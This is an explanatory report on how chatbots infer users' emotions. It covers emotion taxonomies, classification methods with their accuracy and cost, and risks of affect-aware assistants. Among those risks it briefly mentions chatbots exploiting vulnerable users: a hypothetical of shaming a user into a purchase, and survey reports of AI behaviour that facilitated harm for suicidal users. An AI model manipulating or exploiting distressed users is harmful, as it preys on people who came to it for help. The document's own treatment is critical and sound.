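# Modelling Users' Emotions in Conversational AI: Methods, Accuracy, Risks and Requirements

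## What it means for a chatbot to model a user's emotions

Emotion inference means concluding what someone feels from what they say or do. People do it constantly, and chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to write by predicting text) now do it too, usually from typed words alone. Researchers use "affect" to mean feelings, moods and emotions in general. An affect-aware assistant is a chatbot designed to change its behaviour according to the emotion it infers.

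In one test message, a user tells a chatbot that they have had no job for 18 months, that their savings have run out and that an eviction notice has just arrived. The message ends with "I don't know what to do anymore." *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses it as one of twelve prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, and labels the emotion "desperate".

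That is a fair description of the expressed emotion, meaning what the message conveys. The felt emotion, meaning what the user experiences, could be different, such as shame, anger at a landlord, or the numbness that sometimes follows weeks of panic. The user's need is separate from both. The user may have a deadline for answering the notice and not know it, and may also just want someone to listen. There is also the risk of serious harm. The last sentence of the message could express ordinary exasperation or suicidal thoughts, and the text alone doesn't show which. A chatbot can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, a warm reply that accurately identifies the despair but doesn't mention the deadline may help less than a dry one that gives the number of a tenants' advice line.

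Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, similarly distinguishes between the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion the speaker is trying to convey and the emotion a reader perceives. Developers often claim to measure felt emotion when their data captures only perceived emotion. Mohammad thinks that no machine can determine a person's true emotional state, but that a machine can infer some small part of it, in some contexts, well enough to be useful. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' labels with the labels writers gave their own texts. Human annotators and language models both fell well short of matching the writers' labels, though the models almost always did better than the humans.

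### Sentiment, emotion, mood and mental health

Sentiment is an attitude towards a target, such as a phone or a politician, and systems usually report it as positive, negative or neutral. Scoring the eviction message as "negative" gives the operator little information, because fear, grief and rage would all get the same score, and each calls for a different reply.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes its working definition of emotion from a psychology textbook: an immediate positive or negative response to an event or a thought, made up of bodily changes, behaviour and conscious feeling. A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and often has no obvious trigger. American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual of 1980 compared emotion to weather and mood to climate. Not everyone accepts this distinction. The American Psychological Association gives two definitions of mood; in one it is short-lived,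 and in the other it can last for weeks. A chatbot can guess at an emotion from one message, but it needs many messages over days to guess at a mood, so Mohammad treats tracking emotion over time as a separate task.

A mental-health condition such as depression is harder to infer from a user's messages than an emotion is. To diagnose it, a clinician asks about duration, sleep, appetite, daily functioning and other things that a user may never type. Misery alone is not enough for a diagnosis, since someone facing eviction after 18 months without work has good reason to be miserable. Mohammad accepts emotion recognition in health care where it assists clinicians who also have other sources of information.

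The available emotional cues also depend on whether the user speaks or types. A voice carries pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and tremor, some of which the speaker does not control. Text instead offers word choice, punctuation, emoji and sometimes the time the message arrived, and its author can edit it before sending. Typed messages therefore give fewer involuntary cues, but they often state the cause of an emotion outright, as the eviction message does, whereas a shaking voice shows only that something is wrong. A voice recording can also legally count as biometric data, while the content of a typed message does not.

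### Why a text predictor tracks emotion

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has a stack of layers between its input and output. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token and revises that list using the tokens before it. These numbers are called activations, and they must contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far.

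Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of human writing. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Suppose a character in a story has just opened an eviction notice and the author's next word is "trembling". To use invented numbers, a model whose activations don't represent the character's fear might give that word a probability of 0.05, while a model that tracks the fear might give it 0.20, which reduces the penalty from 3.00 to 1.61. Similar reductions are available throughout novels, forums and chat logs, so training favours models that track emotion even though nobody set that as a goal. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same argument, noting that a frustrated customer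 phrases things differently from a satisfied one and that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

The argument is limited because pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, so a felt emotion affects training only where it affects the words. A model trained this way is probably better at predicting how people express and describe emotion than at inferring what a particular person privately feels.

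A model that has only been pretrained might continue the eviction message with another paragraph of the user's troubles, because the text could plausibly go on that way. In post-training, developers train the model further, typically on example conversations and ratings of its replies, until it reliably writes the part of a helpful AI answering a user. Sofroniew and colleagues compare this to an author writing a character in a novel. The model retains what it learned about human emotion in pretraining and draws on it in situations the developers' instructions don't cover.

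### Three forms of an inference

An *implicit representation* is a pattern in a model's activations as it processes a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found such patterns in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call them emotion vectors, and altering them changed the model's behaviour. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. The patterns track whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text, and the model can recover other emotional information from earlier tokens. The researchers found no lasting record of the user's state. The patterns form without anyone deciding to collect this information, and a developer who trains on human writing cannot easily prevent them. The user cannot see them or object to them. The ethical question is therefore mainly how they affect the reply, which could become more considerate or just more flattering.

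An *explicit label* is a category that the system writes out, such as "despair". Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, get one by adding the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to a text and looking at which emotion words the model gives a high probability. Unlike a pattern of activations, a label is something an operator can show on a dashboard, use to route a complaint or pass to an advertising system. Someone can also check whether the label is correct. Labels therefore raise questions about accuracy, who receives them and whether users know they exist. Mohammad asks developers to disclose automated decisions and to give people a way to contest them.

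A *stored profile* is a record kept after the conversation ends. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory feature, from a pool of 80 users who donated their data. For 96% of the entries, they found no user request to remember anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and may have missed some indirect requests. Psychological content, mostly wishes and goals, appeared in 52% of the entries. Of those, 14%, or roughly 150 entries, included emotions. One recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

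A stored entry saying that a user is lonely may have been accurate when it was written, but the chatbot may still rely on it months after the loneliness has ended. Keeping such records also raises questions of consent, access, correction and deletion, and the company may find a new use for them. An assistant can respond to emotion without writing a label, or use labels without storing them.

### From ELIZA to general assistants

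Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), the first famous chatbot, had no model of emotion. It matched keywords and turned users' sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might, and people confided in it anyway. Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* (1997) named the field. Researchers then built emotion datasets, including IEMOCAP for recorded conversation and GoEmotions for text, and in 2018 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues released a collection of dialogues for training chatbots to reply with empathy. For most of this time, developers had to train a classifier to recognise emotion. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) notes that with a language model, an instruction in plain words can be enough.

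In 2026 such inference matters in several kinds of product. Mental-health tools are the oldest. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) mentions Woebot, which delivered cognitive behavioural therapy content in a randomised trial, Wysa, which combines conversation with structured exercises, and Therabot, a generative chatbot fine-tuned by experts and also tested in a randomised trial. Companion apps sell a relationship with the chatbot, and the company behind one of them, Replika, reported more than 40 million users in 2025. Customer-service systems look for anger or frustration, often to decide when a human should take over.

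General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are a difficult case because their makers built them mainly for tasks. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes emotional support from these assistants as a by-product of ordinary work, in which someone asks for information or help with a document and the conversation drifts to how they feel about it.

Estimates of emotional chatbot use depend heavily on what is counted. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, one in ten US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support, while 42% use them to search for information. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) finds that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots, but this includes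 advice on life decisions and role-play. The share is smaller when conversations are counted instead of people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are affective, a category that covers support, advice and companionship.

### An example assistant, and what it stands to gain or lose

A general-purpose, text-only assistant might have one million weekly users, who come for recipes, spreadsheets and cover letters. Some of them are upset, and the assistant's developers want it to respond well to them. A user might mention being evicted halfway through a request to format a CV. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same rate, this assistant would have 1,500 such users every week.

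The team has good reasons to want emotion inference. An assistant that cannot tell distress from a routine query will answer the eviction message with CV tips. Mohammad argues that systems with no ability to infer emotion end up offensive and unempathetic. Support that is available at any hour may also reach people who would not otherwise ask for help. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental-health problems and had used an AI system for emotional support. Most already had professional care, and the respondents' most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. Among the social and emotional users in Elon University's survey, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset. Clinical trials of specialised chatbots have found reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate conditions. This is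 stronger evidence than a survey of people who chose to keep using a product, but the trials tended to leave out acute cases and did not test general assistants.

The same ability can do harm. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) warns that misreading a user's emotions can cause discomfort. Accurate readings can also be exploited, and Mohammad's list of inappropriate uses includes advertising aimed at people when they are emotionally vulnerable. In "Chatbots shouldn't use emojis" (*Nature*, 2023), the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz argued that a chatbot that simulates feeling can turn a user's empathy against them, for instance by shaming them into an expensive purchase. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, benefits were widespread, but participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more reliance on AI and more AI behaviour that facilitated harm.

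Chatbots may have little effect on the average user's loneliness. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10% said that chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% that chatbots had made it worse and 45% that nothing had changed. The other 40% had never used one. Among users, about one in six felt less lonely and one in twelve felt lonelier, but these groups contained only about 50 and 25 people. The general public is more pessimistic. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center (2026) survey that asked 3,488 US adults in June about people who turn to chatbots for support with loneliness. In that survey, 39% said that chatbots do more to hurt these people and 19% that they do more to help. Respondents were giving opinions about other people's experience,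 and many said they were not sure.

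## Choosing which emotions to tell apart

An assistant that labels emotions needs a taxonomy, which sets out which emotions count as distinct and how they relate to one another. Psychologists drew up most of the taxonomies that developers now use, to explain facial expressions, map the vocabulary of feeling or help people report their own emotions. These taxonomies differ even on ordinary cases such as love, which is one of six basic categories in one, a blend in another and missing from a third. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, suggests treating love as a long-term attitude towards a person rather than an emotion.

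### Lists and trees

The best-known short list is Paul Ekman's: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Kim and Klinger (2018), in *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies*, trace the theory behind it to Ekman's mentor Silvan Tomkins, who first set it out in the early 1960s. After a field study published in 1969, Ekman and two colleagues concluded that people are born with the facial displays of fundamental emotions, though each culture has its own rules about when to show them. In Ekman's theory, emotions are separate categories that vary in strength but do not blend. The evidence came from facial expressions, which are not available to a text-only assistant.

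In 1987, Phillip Shaver and colleagues started from words instead. According to Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison's *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language* (1999), Shaver's team compiled several hundred English emotion terms and asked American undergraduates to rate, on a four-point scale, how certain they were that each noun named an emotion. A new group of students then took the 135 nouns with an average rating of at least 2.78 and sorted them by similarity.

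A hierarchical cluster analysis turned the sorting into a tree. It typically starts with every word on its own, joins the two that people most often put together, and keeps joining the nearest words or groups until one group is left. The tree gives many small groups if cut low down and a few large ones if cut near the top. Shaver's team found 25 clusters of near-synonyms, six broader categories above them, and above those only a division into positive and negative. Okawa and colleagues give the sizes of the six categories: 37 words for sadness, 33 for joy, 29 for anger, 17 for fear, 16 for love and 3 for surprise. These numbers describe the English vocabulary, not how often people feel each emotion. There is also some doubt about what the students were judging, because Hupka and colleagues mention later evidence that people who rate the similarity of emotion words may go by which emotions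 tend to occur together in life rather than by what the words mean.

GoEmotions, which Dorottya Demszky and colleagues published in 2020, is a flat list of emotions made for labelling Reddit posts. It has 27 emotions plus "neutral", each with a definition and sometimes an emoji. It includes conversational states that Ekman's list leaves out, such as curiosity and realization. Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven, drawing on both Ekman and Shaver because psychologists don't agree on a set of basic emotions.

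### Circles

In *A General Psychoevolutionary Theory of Emotion*, Plutchik (1980) derived eight primary emotions from problems that animals must solve to survive. Each emotion is part of a chain of events. For example, a threat leads to the thought "danger", then to fear, running away and protection. The loss of a valued person leads to a sense of isolation, then to sadness, crying for help and being taken back into the group. The eight emotions form four pairs of opposites: joy and sadness, anger and fear, acceptance (later "trust") and disgust, and surprise and anticipation. Each varies in intensity, from fear to terror for example, and all other emotions are mixtures of these eight. Plutchik's judges described a mixture of anger and sadness as envious, and one of acceptance and joy as affectionate.

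A circle can place similar emotions side by side and opposites 180 degrees apart. Plutchik and H. R. Conte tested this arrangement on 40 emotion words. Judges compared each word with three reference words on a seven-point scale from "identical" to "completely opposite", and the researchers converted the average ratings into angles. Other judges rated the same words on 20 general scales of meaning, covering how good, strong and active each seemed. Two dimensions accounted for 88% of the variation in those ratings, and almost all the words fell near the edge of a circle. The angles from the two methods correlated at 0.90.

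Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, described feelings using two dimensions instead of a set of primary emotions. Each feeling is a point on a plane whose axes are valence, or how pleasant it is, and arousal, or how activated the person is. Eight feelings mark positions around a circle on this plane: pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled first drawing the circle on a chalkboard from intuition alone. In the 1980 study, 36 students arranged eight such words around a circle. Ten produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation with the prediction was 0.80. Russell also found support in 343 people's reports of how they felt at the time, so the evidence for the circle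 isn't limited to judgements about words.

In *The GRID meets the Wheel*, Scherer, Shuman and colleagues (2013) raise two main objections to mapping emotions by pleasantness and arousal. Anger and fear land in almost the same place, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Mild sadness is also hard to separate from intense sadness, because arousal is often low in both. The researchers prefer to replace arousal with control, meaning how much power the person has over the situation.

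That preference comes from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate events. Scherer defines an emotion as a coordinated change in thought, body, expression, readiness to act and feeling that begins when someone judges an event relevant to their major concerns. The person checks, often without noticing, whether the event is pleasant, whether it helps or obstructs their goals and whether they can cope with it. An eviction notice obstructs any tenant's goal of staying in their home, but a tenant who expects to win in court may be angry, while one who sees no way out may be afraid.

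The University of Geneva's *The Geneva Emotion Wheel* describes a questionnaire that arranges 20 families of emotion around a circle, with valence and control as the axes and dots of five sizes to show intensity. Respondents can mark several families, or choose "None" or "Other". People use it to report their own emotions, so an assistant could show it to a user, but commercial use requires a licence.

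"Emotion wheel" can therefore refer to several kinds of diagram, in which distance from the centre means different things. On the usual flat drawing of Plutchik's wheel, emotions get stronger towards the centre. On the Geneva wheel, they get stronger towards the rim. In Russell's 1980 plot, distance from the centre showed how consistently the students had placed a word. Okawa and colleagues use "emotion wheel" for Shaver's tree bent into a ring, where words become more specific towards the outside and emotions on opposite sides need not be opposites. Macmillan's *A model of primary emotions*, a textbook figure of Plutchik's scheme, comes with a warning that it is not directly comparable with the circle of affects, although the two look similar. A paper reporting that a language model has reproduced "the emotion wheel" may well be referring to Shaver's tree.

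### Are the categories real?

Kim and Klinger report the criticism that the structure of Plutchik's wheel has no empirical support. The correlation of 0.90 does support a circular pattern of similarity, but only between words, because both of Plutchik's methods asked people about words. It doesn't show that there are exactly eight primary emotions, or that the others are mixtures of these. Kim and Klinger also cite the complaint that the model fails to explain how everyday emotions such as relief and pride arise from the basic ones. The wheel is a reasonable way to arrange labels on a screen, but a developer shouldn't compute "love" by adding a joy score to a trust score.

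Any list of English emotion words will fit some cultures poorly. Hupka and colleagues found that a fifth of the languages they sampled use one word for both envy and jealousy. They also cite an ethnographer's report that Tahitians use general terms, such as feeling ill, troubled or fatigued, for what an English speaker would call sadness. A classifier trained on English labels might treat those descriptions as statements about health.

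Their own results are still among the better replies to the cultural objection. They searched dictionaries of 64 languages for Shaver's 25 clusters, and every language had words for anger, guilt, adoration, alarm, amusement and depression. They also cite a comparison of 15 emotion terms in English and Japanese, in which speakers of the two languages shared 66% of the structure of meaning. Only 6% was specific to a culture, and the rest was individual variation and measurement error. The dictionary test was lenient, however, because a language passed if it had a single word from anywhere in a cluster. The results also don't favour Ekman's list in particular, since some of the languages had no word for disgust, which is on the list, and all of them had one for guilt, which is not. In Finnish, *Networks of Emotion Concepts* found clear clusters for happiness, anger and sadness, but fear was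 only part of a larger cluster of distress and sadness.

Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *Solving the Emotion Paradox* that scientists have not found clear and consistent criteria for when an emotion is present, even though people believe they know one when they see it. Barrett proposes that people construct emotions. They experience a pleasant or unpleasant feeling as an emotion by categorising it, using what they know about emotions. On this view, instances of fear don't share an essence as samples of gold do, so a detector can at best predict which category the user would apply.

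Defenders of basic emotions use as evidence how often people identify emotions from facial expressions. Hupka and colleagues cite a review in which people did so 62% to 95% of the time, depending on the emotion and the culture. Ekman's display rules could explain some of the cultural differences. These rates don't refute Barrett, because they measure whether observers agree with the expected answer, and observers who had all learned the same concepts might also agree.

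This criticism applies less to the dimensional model, which Barrett has defended. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, argue that two dimensions are enough to describe affect, because the same two recur in people's reports of their feelings, in emotion words across many cultures and in ratings of faces. Yik (2009), in *Studying affect among the Chinese*, reports strong support for the circle. With pleasant states fixed at 0°, activated states were at 85° and unpleasant ones at 167°, close to the ideal 90° and 180°.

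*The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* finds that representing the meanings of emotion words in three languages takes four dimensions: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability, in that order of importance. Russell argued in 1980 that extra dimensions describe beliefs about an emotion's causes and consequences, not the emotion itself. That may justify leaving them out of a theory of feeling, but it is a poor reason to leave them out of an assistant, which usually has to respond to what caused the emotion.

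In *The Universality of Emotion*, Irish (2025) surveys the debate in eight fields over whether emotions are universal, and calls the choice between "universal" and "not universal" increasingly unhelpful. A development team can leave that debate unsettled, treat its labels as working categories for one language, and check them again before launching in another.

### One message under four schemes

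The message from the unemployed user facing eviction, which ends "I don't know what to do anymore", shows how the schemes work in practice. These readings are plausible, but another reader could defend different ones.

| Scheme | Plausible reading | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutchik's wheel | Intense sadness mixed with fear | The strength of the emotion, and the mixture of loss and threat | What the user has lost and what is threatened |
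| Shaver's tree | Despair, a kind of sadness | A specific word, with a broader one to fall back on | The fear, which belongs to another branch |
| Russell's circle | Very unpleasant, arousal unclear | How bad the user feels | The difference between fear and anger |
| GoEmotions | Sadness, perhaps also fear or nervousness | Several emotions at once | The hopelessness, since the list has no word for despair |

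Arousal is unclear because a panicking user and an exhausted one could type the same sentence. The GoEmotions category "confusion" can also mislead, because it fits the literal words of the last sentence but not what the user meant by them.

None of the four readings includes the eviction notice or the possible risk of suicide. Appraisal theory gets closer because it describes the user's situation: what has happened (an eviction notice), which goal is at stake (a home) and how much control the user seems to have (very little). An assistant could start to write a useful reply from these details, but hardly from "sadness, 0.8".

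### Fine categories and agreement between labellers

A longer list of categories can record finer distinctions, but people agree less often on which category applies. Before arranging the circle, the 36 students in Russell's study sorted 28 emotion words into eight categories. They put "frustrated" under distress 19 times, depression 6 times, arousal 5 times, misery 4 times and excitement twice. Two students picked at random would have agreed on this word only 32% of the time. Merging distress, misery and depression into one category, and arousal and excitement into another, raises agreement to 68% for the same answers. Russell's explanation is that emotion words have fuzzy boundaries, so one category shades gradually into the next.

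Okawa and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They had GPT-4o write 20 short scenarios for each of Shaver's 135 words without using the word itself, then asked Llama 405B, a large open-weight model, to name the emotion. The model found the exact word 15.2% of the time and the right one of the six broad categories 87.1% of the time, so about 85% of its mistakes were within the right category. The first score is better than it looks, because random guessing among 135 words would succeed less than 1% of the time. The second is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "sadness" would score 27% on the broad categories. Each scenario was also built around a single emotion, which real messages often are not. Matching what writers say they feel is a separate and harder test.

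Merging labels can also hide useful distinctions. Irritation and rage both belong to anger, but a complaints department may want to treat them very differently. A team that isn't sure how much detail it needs should collect the finer labels in its test data and merge them afterwards, as Li and colleagues did, because splitting a coarse label later requires reading the messages again. A tree of labels also lets the system output "despair" when its confidence is high and the broader "sadness" when it is low.

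### Starting from the action

The most useful rule is to start by listing the actions that the labels could trigger. The general-purpose assistant, for example, might carry on with the task, acknowledge the difficulty and ask what would help, offer practical information, or ask about safety and give crisis contacts. The team should then merge labels that lead to the same action and drop any that lead to none. An assistant with only these four actions probably needs far fewer than 27 emotion labels.

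Different products need different schemes. A journal that shows users how their weeks have gone may need only valence. A company that passes angry customers to a human needs "angry" and "not angry", and perhaps a degree of anger. An app that helps people put their feelings into words benefits from a long list of emotions, because the user chooses from it.

Emotion words may be the wrong kind of label for a general-purpose assistant. "Sadness" fits both a user with an eviction notice and a user whose dog died this morning, but the first may need a deadline and a phone number, while the second may want to talk about the dog. If two tenants receive the same eviction notice and one is furious and the other terrified, both still need to know the deadline. The labels "wants practical help" and "wants to be heard" would identify the right response in all these cases. Plutchik's chain from sadness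 to crying for help shows that emotions and needs are connected, but Plutchik called the chain probabilistic, and it doesn't specify which help the person needs.

Need labels have problems too. A need has to be inferred, just as an emotion does, and people often want two things at once or don't know what they want. "May be in danger" is a judgement of risk rather than a need, so it should be a separate label that can accompany any of the others. A user in danger may also want help with a form, and someone at serious risk may send a calm message. Emotion still matters for the wording of a reply. A user who is ashamed of being evicted and a user who is angry about it may need the same information in different tones. The model can adjust its tone without writing an emotion label.

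A team can check this on its own messages before choosing a scheme. Three people could label the same few hundred messages twice, once with emotion words and once with needs, while someone who has not seen the labels decides which action each message calls for. The better scheme is the one whose labels more often lead to that action, provided the labellers also agree reasonably well.

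## Reading emotion from a model's word probabilities

A team can attach its chosen emotion labels to messages by training a separate classifier, asking a language model directly, or reading the probabilities that a language model gives to emotion words. Researchers have also used these probabilities to study how a model relates one emotion to another.

### Three ways to get a label

A separate classifier is usually an encoder, a fairly small neural network that turns a text into a score for each label. Developers start with a general-purpose encoder such as RoBERTa and fine-tune it, or train it further, on messages that people have labelled. For the eviction message, the classifier might return 0.7 for sadness, 0.2 for fear and very little for anything else. It can only output the labels in its training data, so a team that wants to add "despair" has to collect and label examples of it.

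A developer can identify the emotion in a message without labelled data by giving a model the message and asking a direct question, such as "Which main emotion does this message express: joy, sadness, anger or fear?" Changing the labels only requires editing the question. However, the reply is ordinary text, so it doesn't show how close the second choice was, and it occasionally names two labels or none.

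The third method, which researchers call label scoring, uses the model's probabilities before it writes anything. After an unfinished sentence such as "The emotion in this sentence is", the software looks up the model's probability for each emotion label. If a label takes several tokens, the software multiplies their probabilities. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if the model gives 0.30 to "despair", 0.20 to "fear", 0.02 to "anger" and the rest to words that aren't labels, the rescaled scores are 0.58, 0.38 and 0.04.

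Since September 2026, developers have also been able to use *decision models*, which choose from a fixed set of options and report a probability for each. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of one such service, built on its GPT-6 Luna model. OpenAI has not published how the service computes its probabilities, so it is unclear whether it uses label scoring.

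### Accuracy, cost and access

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) compared all of these methods on 12,633 social-media texts in five languages, each labelled as joy, sadness, anger or fear. It scored each system with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) into one number between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the four emotions' F1 scores, so fear counts as much as joy despite being much rarer.

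| System | Method | Macro-F1 | Probability for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the same dataset | Classifier | 0.72 | Yes |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | Classifier | 0.55 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | Direct question | 0.71 | No |
| OpenAI Decisions | Decision model | 0.71 | Yes |
| Jev | Decision model | 0.71 | Yes |
| Strands Decider 2B | Decision model | 0.67 | Yes |
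| Qwen3.5-2B | Direct question | 0.57 | No |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Label scoring | 0.57 | Yes |

On average, the best systems without any training on the datasets scored within about one point (0.01) of the classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the test was too small to rule out a gap of four or five points. Results varied widely between datasets. The fine-tuned classifiers scored 17 to 22 points higher on GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit posts, but 13 to 16 points lower on a set of German Reddit posts. One possible reason for the GoEmotions result is that "joy" in that test merges many positive emotions, a convention that a classifier can learn from examples but a model without them has to guess.

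For a new assistant, the second row of the table is probably the most relevant for classifiers. The team has no labelled messages from its own users yet, so it would have to use a classifier trained on someone else's data, which lowered tabularisai's score by 16 points.

Distinguishing four broad emotions is an easy test. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) used finer labels and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 clearly beat every fine-tuned encoder when the prompt included a few worked examples. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's answers spread over the 28 GoEmotions categories in the same proportions as the annotators' did. They collected 40 answers per post from each of four smaller models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On a scale where 0 means identical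 proportions and 1 means no overlap, the four models scored between 0.45 and 0.59, while a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on GoEmotions scored 0.30. A team that wants to know how much people would disagree about a message therefore still has good reason to label data and train a classifier.

Cost used to be the main argument for classifiers. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that, on a task unrelated to emotion, a million requests cost $7 to $11 with encoders and $463 to $2,702 with prompted models such as GPT-4o. Prices have since fallen a long way. GPT-6 Luna and the two hosted decision models each cost about $20 per million short texts, calculated from Piccolo and colleagues' figures. If the example assistant's million weekly users each send 20 messages, labelling all of them would cost about $400 a week. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens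 for decisions (Willison, 2026, *Release*), so if the system also read 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation with each message, the weekly bill would be $4,000.

Encoders are still much faster. In the study of app reviews, they took 1 to 3.5 milliseconds per sentence, while the fastest prompted model took 160. Piccolo and colleagues measured a median of 229 milliseconds for OpenAI Decisions and 1,107 for a direct question to GPT-6 Luna. The difference matters if the label must be ready before the assistant starts to reply, but hardly at all if the team labels conversations overnight.

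A team can keep a copy of an encoder or an open-weight language model, rerun it a year later and check why it labelled a message as it did. This is harder with hosted models, because their owners can change them without notice and their answers vary between runs. When Piccolo and colleagues repeated their test, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer 95.4% of the time and Jev 98.9%. Access to probabilities has also narrowed. GPT-6 Luna returns a probability only for the answer it chose, which rules out label scoring. Error messages that developers posted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* show OpenAI refusing requests for token probabilities from its reasoning models. Decision models return a probability for each answer, but users of the hosted ones cannot inspect their internals.

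Reading a weak model's probabilities doesn't make the model better. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, picked whichever emotion came first in the list 10.6 percentage points more often than it should have. On one small dataset, its score varied by 31 points depending on the wording of the question and the order of the options. Label scoring fixed neither problem. Strands Decider 2B, which starts from the same base model, did ten points better because of its extra training.

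The probabilities can also be misleading. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the labels given a probability of 0.8 are correct. The average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 9 to 10 percentage points for the decision models and 13 for the classifiers fine-tuned on the same dataset. A standard correction reduced all of these gaps to about 4 or 5 points, but it needs labelled messages. The example assistant's team could reasonably start with a direct question or a decision model, label a sample of its own messages, and train a classifier later if speed or control makes it worthwhile.

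### From probabilities to a tree

Okawa and colleagues used word probabilities to test whether language models arrange emotions in a hierarchy like Shaver's, with specific emotions under broader ones. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences expressing emotions as diverse as possible, with or without words that describe emotions. They added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each sentence and gave the result to GPT-2 and to the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For each sentence, they recorded the model's probabilities for Shaver's 135 emotion words and kept the 100 most likely.

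This gives a table *Y* with one row per sentence and one column per word. The next step is to compute *C* = *Y*ᵀ*Y*, a square table with a row and a column for every emotion word. To fill in the cell for words *a* and *b*, one multiplies their two probabilities in each sentence and adds up the products:

*C*ₐᵦ = Σₙ *Y*ₙₐ *Y*ₙᵦ

The cell in row *a* and column *b* is large if the model often gives both words a substantial probability for the same sentence. Suppose the probabilities of the emotion words add up to one for each sentence, and someone picks a sentence at random and independently draws two emotion words for it using those probabilities. The cell divided by the total of row *a* is then the chance that the second word is *b* when the first is *a*.

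Word *a* becomes a child of word *b* if two conditions hold:

1. *C*ₐᵦ divided by the total of row *a* is greater than a threshold *t*, which the researchers choose between 0 and 1.
2. That ratio is also greater than *C*ₐᵦ divided by the total of row *b*.

In an example from Okawa and colleagues, optimism counts as a kind of joy if the model usually rates "joy" as likely when it rates "optimism" as likely, but often rates "joy" as likely without "optimism". A small example with invented probabilities shows the arithmetic.

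| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.25, which is the cell for joy and optimism. Each word also has a cell for its pairing with itself: 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.49 for joy, and 0.09 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.10 for optimism. The row totals are 1.49 + 0.25 = 1.74 for joy and 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 for optimism. The ratio from optimism to joy is 0.25/0.35 = 0.71, and the ratio from joy to optimism is 0.25/1.74 = 0.14. Optimism becomes a child of joy at any threshold below 0.71, but joy can't become a child of optimism at any threshold because it fails the second condition.

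The two ratios in the second condition have the same numerator, so the condition holds exactly when row *b* has the larger total. A word's total mostly reflects how much probability the model gives it across all the sentences, so of two linked words, the parent is the one that the model gives more probability overall. If the sentences were about job interviews and the two columns of the example changed places, the same calculation would make joy a kind of optimism. The trees probably look sensible because broad emotion words tend to be common, but the algorithm doesn't measure breadth directly.

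Every parent has a larger total than its child, so the links cannot form a loop. If the threshold is low, a word can have more than one parent, so the result is not always a tree. At 0.3, the threshold the researchers used in a later experiment, a word could have up to three parents.

### What the trees looked like

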